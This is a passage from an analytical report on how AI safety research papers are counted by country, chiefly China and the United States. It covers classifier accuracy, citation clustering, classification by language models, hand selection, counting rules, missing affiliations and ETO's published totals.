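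This may not be visible in the combined total for the two countries. If Country B's precision is 0.6, the compiler has flagged 1,600 papers in total and the true number is 1,575, an error of less than 2%. The two countries' errors nearly cancel out in the total, but they make Country B look 50% more productive than it is. If precision and recall were the same in both countries, even a poor method would give a correct comparison, because both counts would be wrong by the same proportion.

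There is reason to expect both kinds of error in counts of Chinese papers. China produces a lot of applied research on computer vision and engineering, in which "safety" and "robustness" often have their everyday meanings, and papers on content security may be mistaken for papers on alignment. Including such papers would lower precision. Recall would fall if Chinese authors more often wrote "security" for work that American authors call "safety". Nobody can tell from these general arguments which effect is larger.

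Finding out would require separate samples for each country. Precision is fairly easy to measure, because a person can read a few hundred flagged papers and see how many belong. Recall is much harder. If 2% of AI papers are about safety and a method finds 80% of them, only about one in 250 of the papers it rejects is about safety, so a person would have to read some 25,000 rejected papers to find 100 mistakes. Compilers usually avoid this by testing the method on a collection with a higher share of safety papers, which makes the result less certain when they apply the method to everything else.

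### ETO's trained classifier

A classifier can learn from examples without a complete list of relevant words, but ETO still had to decide what counted as AI safety research. ETO defines it as work that aims to make AI systems do their intended job in real use, with as few harmful side effects as possible. This includes work on robustness, explainability and unwanted bias, as well as monitoring and controlling AI systems, testing them where people will use them, and research on AI that can work well with people.

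Some exclusions are less obvious. ETO leaves out most research on privacy-preserving machine learning, although many people treat privacy as part of AI safety in the broad sense. It excludes philosophical arguments about what fairness means, but includes methods for building a particular idea of fairness into a system. It leaves out papers on how AI might eventually destabilise governments because the harm is too indirect. Public policy papers are less likely to qualify, even when they discuss AI safety. ETO also excludes papers on using AI against dangers that exist independently of it, such as crime, so *Deep Learning for Site Safety* should be excluded.

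One of ETO's rules of thumb makes a paper less likely to count as safety research if it presents better benchmark scores as the main evidence of its value. Two groups might do similar work on robustness, but one might describe it as a way to prevent failures and the other as an improvement of three percentage points on a standard test. If the second style were more common among Chinese authors, ETO would undercount their work.

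ETO's *Documentation* for its Merged Academic Corpus explains how ETO turned the definition into a classifier. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 papers and marked each one as safety research or not. They took the papers from AI research in general and from conferences, workshops and repositories related to safety. To see how clear the definition was, other researchers at CSET used the same written definition to mark 256 of the papers independently, and their answers matched the staff's 75% of the time.

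ETO next wrote 83 simple rules for guessing whether a paper is safety research. Of these, 69 use words in the title or abstract, the place of publication or the year. The other 14 depend on whether a paper's wording resembles that of a particular group of papers. ETO kept only rules with a precision of at least 74% on a development set. Software combined the guesses into provisional labels for a larger collection, which included 15,000 AI papers that nobody had marked. ETO then trained the classifier on those labels. This technique, called weak supervision, let ETO use far more examples than its staff could read. But because so many of the rules rely on words, the classifier probably shares some of the weaknesses of a keyword search.

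ETO then tested the classifier on papers it had set aside. Precision was 73.1% and recall 79.8%, so roughly a quarter of the papers it flagged were not about safety, and it missed about a fifth of those that were. ETO acknowledges the false positives. The correction formula, precision divided by recall, gives 0.92. This suggests that the true worldwide total is about 8% lower than the number of flagged papers, which is a small error for a subject with such unclear boundaries.

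However, ETO reports one precision figure and one recall figure for all countries combined. In the invented example, when Country B has a precision of 60%, the combined precision for both countries is 79% and the combined recall is 80%. ETO's figures are no better than these, so they cannot rule out an equally large distortion between China and the United States. There is no direct evidence of such a distortion, but ruling it out would require separate tests on Chinese and American papers.

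The accuracy figures are also uncertain. ETO set aside 15% of its papers for the test. If the test set got a proportional share of the hand-marked papers, it had only about 420 of them, of which perhaps a few hundred at most were safety papers. Precision and recall could therefore each be off by several percentage points.

Safety research was also probably much more common among the test papers than in AI as a whole, because some of them came from safety workshops. When safety papers are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the papers a classifier flags, so precision across the whole corpus could be below 73%. But an ordinary paper on speech compression is easier to reject than a near miss from a safety workshop. ETO could settle the question by reading a random sample of the papers it counts.

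The safety classifier runs only on papers that a separate model has already classified as being about AI. That model was trained on the subject tags that authors and editors give to papers on arXiv. A paper excluded at this stage cannot count as AI safety research, whatever its subject. Papers on the law or ethics of AI from outside computer science seem the most likely to be wrongly excluded.

### Grouping papers by their citations

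Researchers who work on the same problem tend to cite the same papers, even when they use different words. A program can use these shared citations to sort papers into clusters, and the person compiling the count can then look for the clusters that deal with safety. *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* is easy to find this way because many papers on adversarial attacks cite it.

Toner and Acharya (2022) used this method at CSET in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, before ETO published its classifier-based counts. They looked for work on robustness, interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) and reward learning, in which a model learns its goal from people's behaviour or feedback instead of being given a fixed one.

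Toner and Acharya began with a list of keywords for each area and left out "distributional shift", a relevant term that too many other researchers use. They then picked 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. Many of these clusters had little to do with safety. One was about AI for spelling correction, perhaps picked because the list included "error correction", and another was about electronic health records. After reading 20 to 30 titles from each cluster, they kept 13. They then read the titles and abstracts of a random sample of papers from each and dropped the clusters in which less than 40% seemed relevant.

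Eight clusters were left, with 15,197 papers. The largest was almost entirely about adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail, and an estimated 96% of its papers were relevant. The clusters on reward learning were much more mixed, since many of their papers were about teaching robots by demonstration, often without considering safety. The estimate for one of these clusters is 81% in the main text and 56% in an appendix. Weighted by cluster size, the estimates imply that a little over 80% of the papers were relevant. That is better than the precision of ETO's classifier, although Toner and Acharya used a narrower idea of safety and could discard the difficult clusters.

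Toner and Acharya could not measure recall, and it may have been low. A safety paper that mostly cites work on another subject ends up in that subject's cluster. For example, papers on reward learning that used deep reinforcement learning may have been placed in a general cluster on that technique. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which Amodei and colleagues set out a programme for technical safety research, was outside the eight clusters, in a cluster of works about the future of AI that also included Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. Toner and Acharya described this cluster separately because it did not consist mainly of technical research on a particular type of safety. They estimated that about 41% of its papers were relevant.

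The United States led in all three areas, but China was much further behind in interpretability than in robustness, so a study of robustness alone would have made China look stronger.

Toner and Acharya also searched with Chinese translations of their keywords and found no further clusters. They inferred that Chinese researchers published such work in English or cited enough English papers to appear in the clusters already found. The check was more informative than it would be today, because CSET's corpus then included material from CNKI, the main Chinese database, and ETO has since lost access to much of the Chinese literature it used to cover. But Toner and Acharya called the check informal, and it could find only whole clusters of Chinese papers, not individual ones scattered among other papers. Their keywords were also mostly technical phrases, so the check gives little information about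 legal or policy writing on 人工智能安全.

CSET used clusters again for *Who Cares About Trust?*, but with a stricter test and a wider subject. According to ETO's post about the study, *Who cares about trust?*, Toney and Probasco searched for words from an American government framework for managing AI risks and selected 18 clusters in which at least a quarter of the papers contained one of these words. CSET lists speech recognition, robotics and word embeddings among the clusters' subjects, so many of the papers were probably not about safety. Toney and Probasco recommended the clusters as places to start reading, which is a more suitable use than counting.

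Clusters have a disadvantage for a yearly tally because new papers bring new citations, and the program then has to sort all the papers again. CSET updated its clusters after Toner and Acharya had chosen eight of them, and by the time their report appeared, those eight no longer existed in the same form. They gave the closest match for each one, but anyone who used the new clusters the next year couldn't be sure whether a change in China's total came from new research or from the new sorting.

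### Asking a language model

Someone compiling a set of papers can now give a language model a written definition and ask whether each paper fits it. This requires far fewer hand-marked examples than training a classifier. Aiken, Dunham and colleagues at CSET used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to find papers on two subjects other than safety. They asked it to summarise each paper's aim and methods in a sentence, then to classify the paper from that summary. Precision was 0.88 and recall 1.0 for papers on the development of large language models, compared with 0.86 and 0.73 for papers on chip design and manufacture. Both subjects have clearer boundaries than AI safety, and ETO still uses its older classifier for safety.

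Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences and searched them for 216 keywords, 114 on safety and 102 on ethics. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to screen the papers that contained at least one keyword, which left 6,442.

They checked the results with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for luck:

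kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Correcting for chance matters because safety papers are rare. Suppose two people each mark 10% of a collection as safety research. If they chose at random, they would still agree on 82% of the collection, mostly on papers that neither marked. If they agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.44.

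Roytburg and Miller's human annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.925 and with the model at 0.91 and 0.94, which suggests that the model was about as reliable as a person. However, the model was given only papers that contained a keyword, so the process still missed any safety paper without one.

The figures also apply to an easier task than most tallies require, because the model only had to separate research on safety or ethics from the rest of AI. Roytburg and Miller then divided the safety papers from the ethics papers by counting keywords of each kind, and found 2,874 papers that used only safety words, 2,959 that used only ethics words and 609 that used both. A broad definition of safety research could include nearly all of the 6,442 papers, while a narrow one might include fewer than half.

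Agreement was much lower in *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of 144 papers from a workshop on trustworthy language processing. One person and two language models sorted the papers into six overlapping categories. The kappas between the person and the two models were 0.89 and 0.78 for fairness and bias, but 0.53 and 0.51 for machine ethics and safety, which is usually considered moderate agreement. Every paper at the workshop was about trust in some sense, so few were easy to sort. For example, a paper on how attacks weaken a model's safety training belongs under both robustness and safety.

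When a language model sorts papers, the definitions it is given can matter more than how well it follows them. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, sorted 69,290 papers from ten conferences to find out how much safety research deals with racial harm, and described the definitions as the main decision in the study's design. A language model put each paper into exactly one of four classes. Safety covered aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse or loss of control. Ethics covered harm to people and groups, including discrimination and loss of privacy. The third class covered robustness and explanation for narrower systems, and the fourth covered everything else in machine learning.

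Under these definitions, the papers Concordia AI counts on backdoor attacks against language-model agents would presumably be safety research. The study that used stickers to make a classifier misread a stop sign would be reliability research, and the study of racial bias in health software would be ethics research. ETO's definition covers all three.

Human review supported the classification by Silva's model in 29 of 34 disputed cases. This is evidence that the model read the definitions correctly, but not that the definitions themselves are right. The share of papers classed as safety rose more than tenfold, from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Stanford HAI's AI Index, which counts responsible AI as a whole, found a share of about 8% at four of the same conferences, barely changed since 2019. How much the subject appears to have grown as a share of research therefore depends on how it is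 defined.

In a comparison with China, a definition like Silva's should at least exclude applied research that merely mentions safety. It would also exclude most of the robustness research on image classifiers, on which Chinese groups have published heavily. China's share could rise or fall, depending on how much fairness and explainability research by American and European groups the definition also excluded.

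Using language models to classify papers makes a count harder to repeat, because companies withdraw old models and a newer one may classify the same paper differently. A compiler who changes models between two yearly editions should therefore run the new one on the old papers too. Otherwise, an apparent rise in Chinese safety research could be due only to the new model labelling more papers as safety research.

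### Choosing papers by hand

Concordia AI chooses papers by hand to build a dataset it can be confident in. A person who reads an abstract can see that "alignment" refers to photographs, or that a paper about "security" is about dangerous misuse. Someone who knows the Chinese laboratories and reads both Chinese and English can also recognise content security when the English abstract doesn't mention it. Hand selection should therefore have high precision, at least by the compiler's own definition of safety.

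Hand selection is too slow for a very large corpus. ETO's earlier edition found about 45,000 safety papers, which it put at roughly 2% of AI research, so the whole field must have produced more than two million papers in six years. Reading that many abstracts at one minute each would take one person nearly 19 years of full-time work. Hand selectors therefore have to start with a smaller set, from a keyword search or from groups they already know, and they miss any safety papers outside it.

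This can affect comparisons between countries. For example, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, assembled 1,780 safety papers to compare them with research on AI ethics. They started with the 383 papers from their earlier review and added 1,397, mostly from the websites of selected laboratories and researchers. They left out papers about a single application, such as safe AI for electrical grids. They name Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and many small British and American groups, but only two Chinese groups, both at Tsinghua University.

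Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that this may have biased the selection. It probably does little harm to their comparison of safety with ethics, but it would make a count of Chinese papers in the collection nearly meaningless. Papers from Peking University or the Shanghai AI Laboratory would appear only if they came from the earlier review or from one of the individual researchers on their list. Precision would be high for both countries, but recall would be much lower for China. Concordia AI may have the opposite bias, since it knows Chinese research best and looks only for Chinese papers.

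Hand selection is also hard to repeat. CSET's researchers disagreed on a quarter of the papers they both read, even though they had the same written definition. Another team following Concordia AI's instructions would probably produce a somewhat different list, and the same team might apply them more loosely as the subject becomes more popular. A classifier at least applies the same rules to every paper, so its mistakes are less likely to change from one year to the next.

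Publishing the list of papers makes these problems easier to check. Anyone can open Concordia AI's database and object to a particular entry. ETO does not publish its full corpus, which contains licensed data, but it releases its safety labels for use with the open catalogue OpenAlex. According to ETO's *Documentation* for that dataset, the same classifier produced these labels and those in its own corpus. An outsider could use them to draw equal samples of Chinese and American papers and measure the precision for each country. To measure recall, they would also have to search for safety papers that the classifier missed.

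## Deciding which papers are Chinese: affiliation, collaboration and counting rules

People who count AI safety papers by country nearly always assign them by the authors' affiliations rather than their nationalities.

ETO's table captions refer to "author nationality", but the figures are based on the authors' organisations. The "substantial contribution from Chinese authors" that Concordia AI asked for in 2024 could mean contributions from Chinese people or from people working at Chinese organisations. In its review of 2024, Concordia AI describes the same database as containing papers "by Chinese institutions", which is closer to ETO's rule.

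Neither description sets a minimum number of authors, so whether to count a paper with mostly foreign authors is a matter of judgement. For example, Concordia AI counts a paper on the risks of using language-model agents in science as Chinese safety research. It was written by an international team that included a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Someone who read "substantial contribution" more strictly might leave it out.

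Affiliation is a good basis for counting the research a country's institutions support. A university or company pays its researchers, gives them computers and influences what they work on, and it must obey local laws. Affiliation is less useful for finding out whether Chinese scientists worry about AI, since many of them work in other countries.

### Full, fractional and lead-author counting

When all the authors work in one country, their affiliations determine which country gets the credit. A paper with authors in more than one country also requires a rule for sharing the credit. Suppose three papers have four authors each. The first has all four at Tsinghua, the second has one at Tsinghua and three at the University of California, Berkeley, and the third has all four at Berkeley.

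Full counting credits the joint paper to both countries, so China and the United States get two papers each, for a total of four, although only three exist. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) notes that critics of full counting often object that the countries' totals add up to more than the world's. Fractional counting by author gives China 1 for the first paper and 0.25 for the second, for a total of 1.25, and gives the United States 1.75.

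Some compilers instead divide a joint paper equally among the countries, however many authors each has. *Statistical relationships between corresponding authorship, international co-authorship and citation impact* (2020) calls this perhaps the most common kind of fractional counting. This method gives each country 1.5.

Other compilers credit the whole paper to one leading author's country. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is usually the senior researcher who supervised it. A compiler may also choose the corresponding author, who answers questions about the paper. The table shows how the three papers are counted under each rule.

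| Rule | China | United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Fractional counting by author | 1.25 | 1.75 | 3 |
| Fractional counting by country | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| One leading author, if that author of the joint paper is at Tsinghua | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| One leading author, if that author of the joint paper is at Berkeley | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If the Tsinghua researcher is a doctoral student who wrote most of the joint paper and a Berkeley professor supervised it, China leads two to one under a first-author rule and trails one to two under a last-author rule. Both rules also fail when authors list themselves alphabetically, as many theorists do. A last-author rule would then favour surnames late in the alphabet, such as Wang and Zhang, and so probably favour China.

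Counting rules can give very different results for papers with many authors. *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), by Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues, called for governments and companies to prepare for very powerful AI. It has 25 authors, four of them at Chinese universities. China gets credit for one paper under full counting, 0.16 of a paper under fractional counting by author, and nothing under a first-author or last-author rule.

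Most bibliometric studies use full counting, according to *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (2015), which argues for fractional counting instead. It says that dividing credit equally can badly misjudge an author's contribution to a single paper, but that such errors should cancel out over all of a country's papers. They will cancel out only if they go in both directions. If researchers in China usually did more than an equal share of the work on joint papers, fractional counting would understate China's contribution no matter how many papers were counted.

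Full counting shows how much safety research people at Chinese institutions took part in, while fractional counting estimates how much of that research they did. Either can suit a particular purpose, but *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018* (2020) found that many studies do not explain their choice of method.

For the comparison between China and the United States, the choice of counting rule probably matters less than the three-paper example suggests, because most papers are not joint. ETO's full count for China, 6,772 safety articles, is 57% of the American one. If a tenth of the Chinese articles were shared equally with American organisations, and we ignore papers shared with other countries, fractional counting would take about 340 articles from each country, and China's total would be 56% of the American one. If a third were shared, it would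 be 53%. The counting rule cannot account for much of the American lead in ETO's data, or for the tenfold gap between ETO's and Concordia AI's totals.

### Laboratories and universities that are hard to place

Some groups in Concordia AI's data are hard to assign to a country because their owner, location and name suggest different ones.

Microsoft Research Asia is American-owned, but its main laboratory has been in Beijing since 1998. Concordia AI named it in 2024 as one of 11 key groups in Chinese safety research. Including it makes sense in a study of what researchers in China are working on. The laboratory recruits from Chinese universities, operates under Chinese law and has trained many people who later led Chinese AI companies. But Microsoft pays for the work and decides whether to continue it, so a study of how much Chinese companies invest in safety should exclude it.

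ETO lists Microsoft, which has 326 safety articles, as an American organisation. If ETO also applies that label to Microsoft's Beijing researchers, their papers count as Chinese only when a co-author works at another organisation in China. Even if all 326 articles came from Beijing and none had such a co-author, counting them as Chinese would raise China's total by less than 5%.

Many of the laboratory's papers have such a co-author. It wrote its paper on the misuse of AI in chemistry with the University of Science and Technology of China, and another, on giving language models a library of safety guidelines, with the International Digital Economy Academy in Shenzhen. *AI Safety in China #5*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, describes a third paper, on using language models for interpretability, led by researchers from the laboratory and the same university. Under full counting, all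 three papers are Chinese, whichever country a compiler assigns Microsoft to. Under fractional counting, that choice would change China's share of each paper.

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, is the reverse case. Its headquarters are in Beijing, and Concordia AI includes its Responsible AI team among the 11 key groups, so the team's papers count as Chinese research in the database. However, Concordia AI left the team off its chart of the groups' locations because researchers based in the United States had done the safety work.

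The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, listed the ByteDance team's paper on unlearning, which means making a trained model lose particular knowledge or behaviour, among the best machine-learning safety papers of 2023. Counting the paper as Chinese is reasonable for judging what Chinese AI companies know and care about, since ByteDance can use the method in its own models. A count of research under way in China should exclude it, and a strict affiliation rule would too if the authors gave an American address. A program that looked up ByteDance's headquarters instead would place the same authors in Beijing.

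Concordia AI accepts a laboratory if it is in China or has a Chinese owner. This generous rule matters a good deal for companies. Concordia AI says that its May 2024 list of key groups had two private company laboratories, which appear to be Microsoft's and ByteDance's. A rule that required both a Chinese owner and researchers in China would have excluded both. By the end of the year the list had five, so the stricter rule might not have excluded them all.

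Hong Kong's universities are hard to classify because the territory is part of China but has its own legal system, research funding and university admissions. Concordia AI includes their work, such as a project led by Ma Yi, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, to design a language-model architecture whose workings people can describe completely in mathematics. Stanford HAI reports Hong Kong separately.

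Including Hong Kong makes sense in a study of all research under Chinese sovereignty. Another reason to include it is that its universities recruit many of their students and staff from the mainland. Separate figures are better for studying how mainland policy affects research, because the mainland's career incentives apply only weakly in Hong Kong. Publishing both combined and separate figures lets readers choose.

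Ma's project also shows that researchers' affiliations change. Ma taught at Berkeley before moving to Hong Kong, and *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023), an early paper by Yu, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues on the design, has mostly Berkeley authors. Counting by the paper's affiliations would credit the United States with work that now continues under a professor in Hong Kong.

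University names also cause mistakes. The Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen is on the mainland despite its name. It took part in a study, listed by Concordia AI, on using language models to detect faked images. There is a Northeastern University in Boston and another in Shenyang, China, so a program that looks only at the university's name can easily assign a Shenyang paper to the United States.

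### Missing affiliations

None of these rules can assign a country to a paper whose record lists no affiliation, as is common for preprints. Missing affiliations lower every country's measured share if the compiler divides by all papers, including those of unknown origin.

Suppose there are 1,000 safety papers: 300 from China, 400 from the United States and 300 from elsewhere, with no joint papers. If a fifth of the papers in each group have no affiliation, the compiler will find 240 Chinese and 320 American papers. China's share falls from 30% to 24% and the American share from 40% to 32%, but China's output is still three quarters of the American figure. Dividing by the 800 papers with a known country would restore the correct shares.

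That correction fails if affiliations are missing more often for some countries than for others. If 30% of the Chinese papers, 10% of the American ones and 20% of the others lack an affiliation, the compiler will find 210 Chinese and 360 American papers. China's output will appear to be 58% of the American figure instead of 75%. Dividing by the 810 papers of known origin gives China 26% and the United States 44%, which still greatly overstates the American lead.

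Large databases can be missing country data for a larger share of papers in one group than in another. *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* (2026) used the OpenAlex catalogue to trace how research leads to patents. OpenAlex had a country for only 70.4% of the 45.9 million papers that the study could link to later patents, but for 95.2% of the 683,222 papers on the shortest routes from research funded by the US National Science Foundation to a patent. The study concluded that the missing records did not affect its own results, but a compiler comparing these two groups would find a much larger share of papers of unknown origin in the first.

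OpenAlex fills some gaps from the exact text of the affiliation. It first tries to match the text to an institution it lists. If that fails, it sends the text to a service that works out the location from the words, so an unlisted start-up can still get a country if its address includes "Shanghai". This doesn't help when the record has no affiliation text.

It is hard to say whether missing affiliations affect the count of safety papers more for China or for the United States. Papers that appear only as preprints are the most likely to lack a recorded affiliation, so the country that publishes more of its safety research this way will be undercounted more. American companies and independent researchers post a lot of alignment work that they never send to a conference. Chinese groups often submit theirs to conferences because their careers depend on it, but the papers that conferences reject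 stay on arXiv. Someone compiling a count could find out by reading the affiliations on the first pages of a few hundred safety papers of unknown origin.

Joint papers can also lose part of their credit. If a database lists the Berkeley address but not the Tsinghua address for the second paper in the earlier example, full counting will credit it only to the United States, and the paper will not appear as a collaboration.

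### Papers by American and Chinese researchers together

Chinese and American researchers wrote about 46,000 AI papers together over ten years, compared with about 19,000 by Chinese and British researchers, according to an analysis by the news organisation Rest of World, reported in OODA Loop's *Despite tensions, U.S.-China AI research collaborations are alive and well*. The analysis used ETO data on AI research as a whole and counted a paper as joint if it had at least one author from each country.

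*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites figures from Stanford's 2023 AI Index showing that the number of joint US–Chinese AI publications roughly quadrupled from 2010 to 2021 but rose by only 2.1% in the final year, the smallest increase in the period. The 2026 paper also found that the share of machine-learning papers with authors in more than one country fell from 2020 to 2024, and it links this to less collaboration between China and the United States.

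The proportion of joint papers can fall even if their number doesn't, because Chinese researchers now publish so much more with one another. Wired's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI Than You Think* (2026) found that 141 of 5,290 NeurIPS papers in 2025 had authors from both US and Chinese institutions, up from 134 of 4,497 in 2024. Their share of all papers fell slightly, from 3.0% to 2.7%. Wired used an AI coding tool to read the affiliations, so the numbers may contain errors.

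The United States and China can produce many joint papers without particularly favouring each other as partners, because both publish so much. *The Impact of International Collaborations with Highly Publishing Countries in Computer Science* (2025) describes joint work between China, the European Union and the United States in engineering and technology as commonplace. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) studied science in general and measured how strongly countries favour each other as partners, not just how many papers they wrote together. It found that the tendency of American and Chinese researchers to work together was minimal and had weakened further since 2015.

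The United States also collaborates with more countries. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) mapped significant collaborations on AI papers from 2017 to 2021 and linked the United States to 46 countries but China to only 17, mostly neighbours and allies. Under full counting, the American total therefore probably includes papers written with a wider range of countries than the Chinese total does. The map ends in 2021, before most of the growth in Chinese safety research.

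The counting rule can change how much researchers seem to collaborate across borders. *Constructing bibliometric networks* (2016) mapped which universities publish together. National borders seemed to matter little under full counting, but most collaboration seemed to stay within them under fractional counting. A few papers with authors at very many universities caused the difference, because full counting records a link between every pair of universities on a paper. Large safety benchmarks and international reports could have the same effect on a map of safety research.

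Few figures cover international collaboration on safety alone. ETO's tables list each country separately and do not show how many articles two countries share. In Stanford HAI's count of responsible-AI papers for 2025, the figures for the seven countries and regions in the table above add up to 1,641, although there were only 1,521 papers. Some papers must therefore have authors in more than one of these places, but the totals do not show which. If American and Chinese institutions collaborated as often on responsible-AI papers as on NeurIPS papers that year, the count would include about 40 joint papers.

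Concordia AI cites three 2024 papers on frontier risks as strong cases of international collaboration: one on the risks of language-model agents in science, one testing the safety of language models in chemistry, and one testing their safety across a range of scientific tasks. All three concern the misuse of science, a danger that crosses borders easily. Concordia AI chose these papers as illustrations, and three are too few to show whether researchers prefer to collaborate on this subject.

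### Researchers trained in China who work abroad

A paper with only American affiliations may still be largely the work of people who studied in China. The *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, by the Paulson Institute's research group MacroPolo, estimates how common this is in AI as a whole. It looks at researchers who had papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2022 and uses the country of their first degree as a guide to where they came from. This is easier to find than citizenship, but it misclassifies people who went abroad for their first degree.

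About 47% of the authors had a first degree from China, but only 28% of all the authors worked there. Even if everyone working in China had also studied there, at least two fifths of the Chinese-trained authors must have worked abroad. Many were in the United States. At American institutions, 38% of the authors had a first degree from China and 37% had an American one.

Assigning papers by where their authors studied would give China a much larger share than assigning them by affiliation. But the gap has narrowed, because a larger share of authors work in China now than in 2019, when the figure in MacroPolo's data was only 11%. Some of the growth in Chinese papers since then may have come from graduates staying in China who would previously have left.

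The Carnegie Endowment's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) followed up 100 Chinese researchers from the 2019 data who had been working at American institutions and found that 87 still were. A rise in China's affiliation count is therefore more likely to come from new graduates than from a mass return of established researchers.

MacroPolo and Carnegie studied leading AI researchers in general, and safety researchers' migration patterns may differ. The shortage of paid safety posts in China gives graduates who want to specialise in safety an extra reason to leave. If they leave more often than other AI graduates, counting by affiliation will understate China's role in training safety researchers even more than it does for AI researchers as a whole.

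## The worldwide count by the Emerging Technology Observatory

ETO's *Research Almanac*, last updated in August 2026, counts safety papers through a series of automatic steps. A change in any of these steps can alter a country's total even if its researchers publish as much as before.

### How a paper enters the count

The invented study of face recognition by researchers at Tsinghua and Stanford can show how these steps work.

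Both versions of the face-recognition study, the 2023 preprint and the 2024 conference paper, enter the Merged Academic Corpus, which ETO builds from five sources: arXiv, OpenAlex, the academic search engine Semantic Scholar, the machine-learning site Papers with Code, and The Lens, a commercial database of papers and patents. A program then treats two records as the same paper if they match on two of four items: title, abstract, reference list and DOI. One match is enough if the year or the authors' surnames also match. The two versions have different titles and years, but they share an abstract and a list of authors, so ETO would merge them and keep the earlier date, 2023. If the authors had also rewritten the abstract and added references, ETO would probably count the study twice.

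The paper next needs an English title or abstract. Many Chinese journals print an English abstract above the Chinese text, so their articles can meet this condition, but ETO's sources include few of those journals. About half of all articles in the corpus have no abstract in any language, so the later steps can use only their titles.

ETO then runs the study through the model that picks out AI papers and through the safety classifier. The study would probably pass both, because ETO's definition of safety covers fairness.

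The last step is to find the authors' countries. ETO uses a program to match each affiliation, as it appears in the source, to a standard name. Where possible, the program also links the name to the Research Organization Registry, an open list of research institutions that gives their countries. The study adds one paper to China's total and one to the American total. If the arXiv record lacks affiliations, ETO can take them from the conference version, but a preprint that never reaches a conference or journal has no second record to supply them.

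The matching program cannot find a country for 28% of the distinct organisations in the corpus. Many of these are probably obscure or badly recorded names that appear on few papers, so the share of papers affected should be smaller, but ETO's documentation does not give that figure. ETO counts papers without a known country in its worldwide totals but may leave them out of its figures for individual countries.

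### The current figures

The Emerging Technology Observatory lists ten countries for 2019 to 2024. These are the first five:

| Country | Safety articles | Share of world total | Growth, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% |

If 11,829 articles are 21% of the total, there were about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. The counts for the ten listed countries add up to 31,796, or 56% of that total, but their real share is lower because joint papers are counted more than once.

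Thousands of safety articles probably have no recorded country. About 24,000 articles are not credited to the ten leading countries, and Japan, in tenth place, has only 931. For lower-ranked countries to have written the rest, at least 26 of them would need nearly as many articles as Japan, which is hard to believe. For AI research as a whole, the ten leading countries in ETO's table add up to about 69% of the total, so safety articles may lack a country more often than other AI articles, perhaps because so many are preprints.

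### Why China's share has stayed at 12%

ETO has published three editions of these figures, each covering six years. *The state of global AI safety research* covered 2017 to 2022, and a later post covered 2018 to 2023. The table compares them with the current edition. The country totals for the first two editions, and the worldwide total for the current one, are calculated from ETO's percentages.

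| | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safety articles | about 30,000 | about 45,000 | about 56,000 |
| Share with American authors | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| Share with Chinese authors | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Articles with American authors | about 12,000 | about 13,500 | 11,829 |
| Articles with Chinese authors | about 3,600 | about 5,400 | 6,772 |
| Chinese articles per American article | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

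The American share has almost halved. China's share has not changed, even though its output grew more than five times as fast as American output in percentage terms.

A country's share of papers depends on how fast its output grows compared with the whole world's, so growth in the United States alone is little help in explaining China's share. ETO put worldwide growth at 315% in the first edition and 312% in the second. If the world kept up that pace from 2019 to 2024, China's 365% growth was only a little faster, and its share would have risen only slightly.

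But the ten listed countries account for only part of the worldwide growth. Apart from China and India, their output grew by between 66% and 177%. If each country's output grew at a steady rate, the ten together published about 3,200 articles in 2019 and 8,300 in 2024. World output, growing by 312%, would have risen from about 4,100 to 17,000. The ten countries' share would then have fallen from more than three quarters to about half, while the number of all other articles would have risen about ninefold. Even if worldwide growth was only 250%, the number of other articles would have risen more than fivefold.

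Some of that increase probably came from smaller countries. India's output rose almost sixteenfold, and output may also have risen quickly in other countries that started with few papers. But India was an exception even among the ten, and dozens of smaller countries probably did not all match its growth.

Missing affiliations could explain much of the remainder. If more articles lacked a country in 2024 than in 2019, that would push down every country's share. China's share could still stay at 12% because its faster growth made up for the articles that ETO couldn't assign.

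There is some evidence of such losses in OpenAlex, one of ETO's sources. *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex* (Jahn, 2025) examined more than 13 million articles that major commercial publishers had released since 2018, and concluded that publishers had probably failed to send enough affiliation data to Crossref, the organisation that registers DOIs for most journals. Technical problems also seem to have occurred when OpenAlex moved to a new version, Walden, in November 2025. Coverage was unusually low for the publisher Elsevier, with only about 6% of its 2025 articles having any affiliation data in Walden, according to a message to OpenAlex users, *Decrease in affiliation metadata*.

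ETO's figures end in 2024, so they don't include those articles. ETO has other sources that may supply what OpenAlex lacks. But if earlier years have a milder version of the same problem, it would affect journal articles most, and so probably reduce China's count more than the American one. Missing data on arXiv papers would reduce the American count more if American researchers leave more of their safety work as preprints.

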